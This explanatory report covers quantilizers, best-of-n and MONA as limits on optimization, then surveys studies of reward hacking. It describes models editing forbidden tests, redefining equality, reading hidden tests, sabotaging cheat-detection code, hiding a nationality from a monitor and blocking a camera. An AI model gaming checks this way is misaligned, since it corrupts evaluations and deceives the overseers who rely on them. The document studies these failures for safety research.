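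Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only that the base policy's average harm is at most k, no other rule can achieve a higher average U with the same limit on worst-case harm. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. So to keep worst-case harm to k/q, the agent cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. A quantilizer gets the highest average U within that limit by making the top-scoring actions 1/q times as likely until their probabilities add up to 1.

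Readers of *Explained simply quantilizers* asked two questions that can be answered from the proof. One wondered why the agent shouldn't always take the action at the 95th percentile. If the base policy takes that action once in a billion times, always taking it could multiply the average harm by a billion, even if its score is ordinary. Another suggested skipping the top and drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile. This lowers average U but leaves the worst-case bound the same, since the harm could lie anywhere in the ranking. Skipping the top makes sense only if the designer has reason to think the errors are concentrated there.

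### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Best-of-100 sampling has the same bound on average harm as a 0.01-quantilizer. It makes no action more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy, so the average harm is at most 100 times the base policy's. This holds even though the last step is an argmax, because the argmax is taken over only 100 actions sampled at random from the base policy.

| Rule | Largest factor by which any action becomes more likely | KL divergence in nats | Average percentile on the proxy |
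|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 4.6 | 99.5 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 99.0 |
| 0.027-quantilizer | 37 | 3.6 | 98.7 |

Best-of-100 has a lower divergence than the quantilizer because 37% of the time none of its draws falls in the top 1%. The quantilizer gets higher proxy scores for the same bound on harm. If the two are matched on divergence instead, best-of-100 gets higher scores but has a weaker bound.

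A KL budget alone protects much less than a quantilizer does. With a budget of 4.6 nats, the same KL divergence as the 0.01-quantilizer's, a policy could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to 38%, while the quantilizer could raise it to at most 0.01%.

A contributor to *Explained simply quantilizers* describes how to build a quantilizer from a language model. The developer samples outputs to estimate the score that only the top 1% exceed, then draws new outputs until one exceeds it, which takes 100 draws on average. The contributor considers best-of-n simpler and almost as good. A developer could also draw 1,000 outputs and pick one of the ten best at random, which keeps the 100-fold limit and reaches an average percentile of about 99.5. All these methods become impractical when q is tiny. With a q of one in a billion, the system would have to search for good actions directly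 and would need another way to estimate how likely the base policy was to produce them.

### How to choose q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true objective as V = U + I, where I is everything the proxy leaves out. If I is never positive and averages at least −k under the base policy, a quantilizer's average V is at least its average U minus k/q. Suppose that U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and that k is 0.005:

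| q | Average U | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The best q here is √(2k), or 0.1. If k were 0.5, the best q would be 1, and the designer should imitate. But the designer is unlikely to know k, because it measures what the designer left out of U.

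The guarantee also depends on I having an upper limit. Suppose one in 100 ordinary actions does unforeseen good worth 1,000 and another one in 100 does unforeseen harm worth 1,000. These effects cancel out under the base policy, but if U happens to rank the harmful action in the top 1%, a 0.01-quantilizer always chooses it and never chooses the good one. Carey proves that when I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. He thinks this is the right model for fully general autonomous tasks, whose effects can spread a long way. When I has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization.

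A quantilizer can limit harm and still provide little benefit. With the independent heavy-tailed error described earlier, whose tail falls as 1/t², a 0.001-quantilizer would achieve an average V of about 0.06, barely above the base policy's average of zero.

### Gillen's wider target

Gillen (2023) proposes in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* to set q based on evidence about how reliable the proxy is. In the simplest version, U and V both range from 0 to 1. If they differ by 0.001 on average over the base policy's actions, then by the same proof as before, they differ by at most 0.1 on average over the choices of a 0.01-quantilizer. A designer could estimate the average error from a validation set of actions with known true values that were not used to learn U. If a better proxy halves the error, the designer can halve q and keep the same guarantee.

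This widens the range of goals that are safe to give a system. A strict maximizer can fail if U is badly wrong about a single option it can reach, whereas a quantilizer needs U to be right only on average over ordinary behaviour. Gillen argues that a designer could therefore give a system one task, such as running an experiment, without specifying the rest of human values.

Gillen's full version replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution over utility functions. The designer sets an upper bound on how much this distribution underestimates the probability of the true values of ordinary policies. The agent picks the mix of policies with the highest average value under the worst utility function that fits the bound. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it leaves out the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too noisy. He expects uncertainty to be easier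 to learn than value, since a rule as simple as "be less sure the further a situation is from the training data" might be enough.

Much of the difficulty then lies in labelling the validation set accurately. If the people who label it overrate confident summaries, the measured error will be too low and so will q. Theoretical bounds don't need a separate validation set but can be very loose. Gillen cites one that puts a digit classifier's error at no more than about 16% when its estimated true error is 1.8%. A designer who relied on a bound that loose would have to make q about nine times as large as necessary.

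One commenter objected that almost any penalty is optimal against some worst case, so the issue is which worst case resembles the problems people face, and Gillen agreed. Another pointed out that developers would always be tempted to optimize slightly harder than the rule allows. Gillen replied that a q derived from theory may be less tempting to adjust than one chosen by hand, but he accepted that the limit on capability creates this pressure.

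### Where the base policy comes from

Turner and Baker, who criticized argmax over plans, also asked where a quantilizer would get its base distribution and its threshold. Gillen answers that the distribution should come from a model that imitates people. It can't be uniform over all possible plans, because useful plans would then be so rare that finding one would take an enormous amount of selection.

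A quantilizer's top 1% is measured by the actions' probability under the base policy, not by their number, so an AI doesn't fill it just by splitting one dangerous action into thousands of variants. A parent commenting on *Explained simply quantilizers* had raised this worry because his children, who earn points for trying new foods, argue that trivial changes to an old food make it new. But if the base policy takes any of 10,000 variants only once in a million times in total, a 0.01-quantilizer takes one of them at most once in 10,000 times.

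The bound is relative to the base policy, so it offers little protection against harms that people commit regularly. If one trader in 100 commits fraud and fraud pays best, a 0.01-quantilizer trained on traders always commits fraud. An imitator may also do harmful things that people never do, which is a problem for KL penalties too. If the imitator does one of these things one time in 1,000, a 0.01-quantilizer built on it may do it one time in ten.

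The base distribution can also change once people know about the rule. In reply to the comment about teachers, Carey describes a school that picks a new teacher at random from those whose students' scores pass a threshold. This works if few of the candidates teach to the test. If candidates start doing so because schools hire this way, even a random pick from the top will usually be someone who teaches to the test.

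MIRI suggests that quantilizers may avoid the satisficer's tendency to delegate to a maximizer, as long as the base policy rarely builds one. Gillen notes that quantilizers don't always preserve their own rule when they modify themselves or build successors. His best guess at a fix is to penalize plans that gain far more power than expected.

### Repeated choices and rare plans

The bound covers one choice. Over 1,000 independent choices, each with a disaster risk of up to one in 10,000, the total risk can reach 9.5%, which is still roughly 100 times the base policy's 0.1%. Harm that depends on a combination of choices can grow much faster.

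Suppose a market crashes if and only if a large trader sells heavily ten days in a row, and a human trader sells heavily on one day in 100. If the human's choices are independent from day to day, the probability of ten such days in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If heavy selling has the highest score each day, a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses daily will sell heavily every day and cause a crash.

The designer can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole ten-day plans, which keeps the chance of a crash below 10⁻¹⁸ but makes the gain much smaller. Suppose a trader's daily scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top 1% each day for 100 days gains about 267 points over the base policy, while choosing once from the top 1% of 100-day plans gains about 27.

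Gillen points out that the agent wouldn't have to write out the whole plan in advance. It could pick its first action at random, with each action as likely as it is frequent among the top plans, then pick each later action the same way from the top plans that begin with the actions already picked. A commenter doubted that a real system could work out these probabilities accurately enough.

A long or difficult task may also have almost no good plans in the base distribution. If one human attempt in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to make a cure likely. The bound then allows average harm to rise a trillionfold. Gillen's rough intuition is that a 0.001-quantilizer of human behaviour is about as capable as the best of 1,000 people. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough. Gillen hopes that helping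 with alignment research is one of them.

### Experiments with quantilizers and softer sampling

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading proxies. In Mountain Car, a car should reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each task, he trained a network to imitate the best-scoring fraction q of human attempts, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. He compared this network with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning on the proxy.

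In all three tasks, the reinforcement-learning agents exploited the proxy and the quantilizers achieved more true reward. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was Video Pinball, the only task where the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee, so the theory was a poor predictor of where they would do well. A shortage of data may be one reason, since with q = 0.01 the Video Pinball quantilizer had only about four attempts to learn from, compared with about 38 in Hopper.

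LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a design to build. Some recent experiments instead use Boltzmann (softmax) sampling. When applied directly to a base policy, this method lacks the quantilizer's cap on how much an action's probability can increase, so the agent may almost always take a rare action if its score is high enough. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues studied, has such a cap because it chooses only among n draws from the base policy.

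*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The system chose among 75 candidates and ran each of 60 test cases ten times. Under one type of scoring error, ordinary best-of-n broke safety rules in 9.8% of runs and completed the task safely in 44.5%. With the soft rule at a setting of 2, these figures were 8.2% and 45.8%. The drop in violations is about ten runs in 600, which could be chance. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

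### Myopic optimization

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, leave the maximization in place and shorten the period it covers. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximize

reward now + expected later rewards.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval now.

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task without seeing its results. In Q-learning terms, the discount factor is zero. The agent can still follow long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look good to the overseer. Training gives it no incentive to prepare an exploit that would earn reward later.

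In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn an immediate reward of 1, and that the code earns another 1 if it passes, which it does every time with easy tests and 60% of the time with thorough ones. Under ordinary training, easy tests earn an average of 2 and thorough ones 1.6. MONA replaces the later reward with the overseer's approval. If that approval is 0.1 for easy tests and 0.5 for thorough ones, the totals are 1.1 and 1.5, so training favors thorough tests.

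The real experiment showed the same pattern over ten runs of each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so almost any code that returned that output would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA had a lower measured reward and did much better on those tests.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on a loan-approval task and a small grid world. In the first, a model given ordinary training learned to hide an applicant's nationality from a monitor by concealing it in its notes, and then to use it in the decision. In the second, an agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both. Even noisy approval worked well, but the exploits could return if approval depended on the actual outcome of an action.

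MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. A model can still flatter a user in one reply, or persuade the overseer that a bad action is a good one. The method also rules out excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have withheld approval. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks it guards against are still limited.

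## What trained models do under strong optimization

Reward changes what a model does, and the motives it ends up with depend on which behaviour the reward happened to strengthen.

### Whether training on reward produces a reward-seeker

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce one.

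Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as a tendency to grab things that look like rubbish. The robot may later work out what the button does. But training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button, so the robot has no particular reason to press it. It may have a reason not to, because pressing the button would teach it to do so again, and it would then collect less rubbish.

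Turner expects trained agents to care mainly about something that accompanied reward, and only weakly about reward itself. One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. He answers that it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects to the same degree. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet few people make that their aim.

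Turner's claim doesn't rule out maximizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the training objective from the objective a trained system may pursue through its own search. In unfamiliar situations, such a system follows its own objective more reliably than the training objective. Turner's robot might therefore search for the plan that collects the most rubbish, with all the problems of an argmax over plans.

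Turner's claim covers only methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An agent that plans by searching for high predicted reward pursues reward by construction, and Turner accepts this for AIXI.

Language models raise another difficulty, which Turner said he had not analysed. His robot starts with no knowledge of reward, but a language model has learned about rewards, tests and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner says that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes more motivated by reward. A model that is thinking about its score when it earns a reward might also become more motivated by reward.

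Researchers have since caught many models cheating on tests, but this doesn't settle the argument. A model that writes the expected answers into its program may be aiming for a high score, or it may have learned that a coding task consists of making the tests pass, and the program would be the same in either case.

### Sudden changes in larger agents

Some of the earliest systematic evidence comes from small agents in simulators. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed proxies for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five, behaviour also changed abruptly.

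In one case, the proxy for short journeys is average speed, as in the traffic simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues. Small neural networks let an automated car merge onto the motorway, which slows the other cars a little, while larger ones stop it on the slip road. Suppose that ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and that merging would leave all eleven at 27. Keeping the eleventh car stopped gives a higher average, 300/11 or about 27.3, even though its passengers never complete their journey.

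The stopped car is at an extreme, since it can't go any slower. Two of the other failures look more like ordinary disagreements about priorities. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average but did political damage that the proxy left out. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but spent more money. At the prices that Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra treatment must have used more than 4,200 units for each visit it prevented, though many doctors might still prefer it.

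Greater ability didn't always make results worse. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points in the real game. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game continued.

Pan and colleagues also found that with longer training on another Riverraid proxy, the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic task, finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy score roughly the same.

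A designer would have had little warning, since the proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation in most cases, even under the trained policies. The researchers tried to flag bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from a trusted policy's, but each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

None of these agents compares plans before acting. Training produced the behaviour through many small changes to the network, and a larger network could learn more kinds of behaviour.

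### When training rewards cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model changes when its training rewards cheating. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that the test software counts as success. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because such tricks worked on them.

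The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations outside this training. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Rewarding the same tricks therefore had different effects depending on whether the model had been told they were acceptable. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever produced an action, although it doesn't show that the model was indifferent to reward.

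The model didn't have to discover the tricks, because the researchers had described them. The experiment is good evidence that training can reinforce a loophole the model already knows, but it is not good evidence of how often a model would find one unaided.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often trained models cheat. The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the instructions imply 2. In the other, two tests require different results from the same code. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed, so any model that passed had cheated.

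When fixing bugs in large software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time if one test was wrong and 54% if two tests conflicted. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

The models had four main methods:

- **Editing the tests**, which the instructions forbade.
- **Changing what "equal" means**, so that any comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
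- **Counting calls**, so that the program gives a different answer the second time it receives the same input.
- **Recognizing a particular test** and returning the answer it expects.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used all four methods.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on how often models cheated. On the short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under looser instructions. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The loosest version told the model both to follow the specification and to pass every test, so a model that cheated was still following one of the two instructions. On the larger tasks, giving models a way to hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude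 Opus 4.1's much less.

This sensitivity is evidence that these models don't pursue a passing result above everything else. A model that did would have no use for an offer of human help, unless it was behaving well because it suspected a test.

More attempts made cheating slightly more common. When models could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, their average rate of honest success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their average rate of cheating on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered honest performance.

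The effect of capability is less clear, because developers can evidently make a stronger model that cheats less. Zhong and colleagues say that more capable models generally cheated more, yet Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four other scenarios, with a similar result. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7, and o3 cheated by far the most, often against instructions.

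These rates come from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't show how often the models cheat when they could do the work properly.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Cheating also occurs on tests that models can pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues mention that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found o3 and other models cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways. In one case, a model replaced the function that the scoring program used to measure time.

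By 2026 the problem was large enough to make one of METR's main measurements unusable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different answers depending on how it counted cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
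|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

The apparent time horizon is therefore at least 24 times as long if a cheat counts as a success. METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Actively looking for information about the scorer goes beyond reusing a familiar shortcut, but reading a hidden answer is still an ordinary loophole that a dishonest student would recognize.

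When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longer tasks, so every attempt on those tasks must have involved cheating. This may be because the tasks were difficult or because their scorers were easier to exploit. METR also notes that the wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats.

Even the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is too high if METR missed some of the cheating. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language models that monitored for cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on large software tasks.

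METR finds the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face spent days trying to get a test's scorer to accept their cheats.

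### Drifting to an extreme that earns less

Language models can also take extreme actions when no flaw in the score rewards doing so. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in charge of simple 100-step simulations. Each model had ten runs per simulation and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

In one simulation, the model has to keep two quantities near a target of 100 while both fluctuate at random. The model earns one point for each unit it adds, but when a quantity is more than 10 above its target, the model loses ten points per step for every unit of excess. In one run, GPT-4o mini did reasonably well for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was more than 220 above its target.

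In another run, the amount the model added grew from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325. By step 99, the second quantity was 10,984 above its target. On that step, the model gained 325 points for what it added and lost almost 110,000 for exceeding the target.

Another simulation resembles the three-goods example. At each step, the model allocates up to ten units between two goods, each with diminishing returns, and loses points if their totals drift apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first good from step 11 onwards, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Before the penalty, this earned about 254 points, while equal totals would have earned 337. The penalty on the last step alone was 460.

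In the three-goods example, maximizing the proxy led to the corner. Here the score rewarded balance, so neither Goodhart's law nor maximization of the stated rewards explains the result. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't claim to know the mechanism, but they suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, fall back on maximizing when uncertain, or have learned the behaviour from training that adds several goals together with fixed weights. Additions that grow by exactly five at a time look a lot like the first of these.

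Both models largely succeeded with a single quantity. With two goods, a hint about balance reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The paper gives no overall failure rates, and both models are now old, so the runs show that such drift can happen but not how common it is today.

### How widely models search

A model would have to search widely to find extremes by itself, but in tests so far, language models tend to search close to what already works. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked three language models to find the best point of an unknown function by proposing points and seeing the results. Each new proposal stayed close to the best point so far, whatever the prompt, even when the models were asked for a method that balances exploration with exploitation. This worked on functions with many good regions, but when the best point was isolated, all three models did worse than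 CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm that spreads its samples more widely.

A model's written reasoning can also be an inaccurate account of its search. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), exploration was mentioned in 92% of reasoning models' written reasoning. But a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with rarer or more novel choices, and was only weakly associated with better coverage of the options.

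Local search makes a model less likely to jump to a remote, strange option, but like Turner's step-by-step planner, the model could still reach one through many small improvements. Developers can also widen the search by running an external search algorithm that uses the model to generate ideas.

### Extremes and ordinary loopholes

| Case | Extreme or loophole | Where it came from | More common with more optimization? |
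|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopped on the slip road | Extreme | Training | Yes, abruptly, with larger networks |
| Early restrictions and extra insulin | Neither, a different balance of priorities | Training | Yes, with larger networks |
| Anthropic's coding model | Loophole | Training on tricks that the researchers described | Yes, with more training |
| ImpossibleBench | Loophole | A few attempts with feedback; role of training unknown | Slightly, with more attempts; mixed across models |
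| GPT-5.6 Sol | Loophole, sometimes elaborate | The model's own investigation; role of training unknown | Highest rate METR had seen, but no controlled comparison |
| BioBlue | Extreme | Unknown, and against the reward | Appeared after more steps; capability not tested |

Loopholes may dominate the language-model cases partly because coding tests are scored pass or fail, so a more drastic cheat earns no extra score. Average speed, by contrast, keeps rising as the car slows other cars less. Coding tests therefore provide little evidence about what the same models would do with a score that had no ceiling.

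Researchers can also count only the cheats they recognize. A hard-coded answer is easy to recognize, but a strange solution that scores well and harms something nobody measured would usually pass as a success.

The role of training is the hardest part to establish from outside the developer. A newer model may cheat more because its training rewarded cheating, because it is better at finding flaws, or because it interprets instructions differently. METR wants independent investigators to determine, among other things, whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would require deep access to the developer's systems and possibly months of work.
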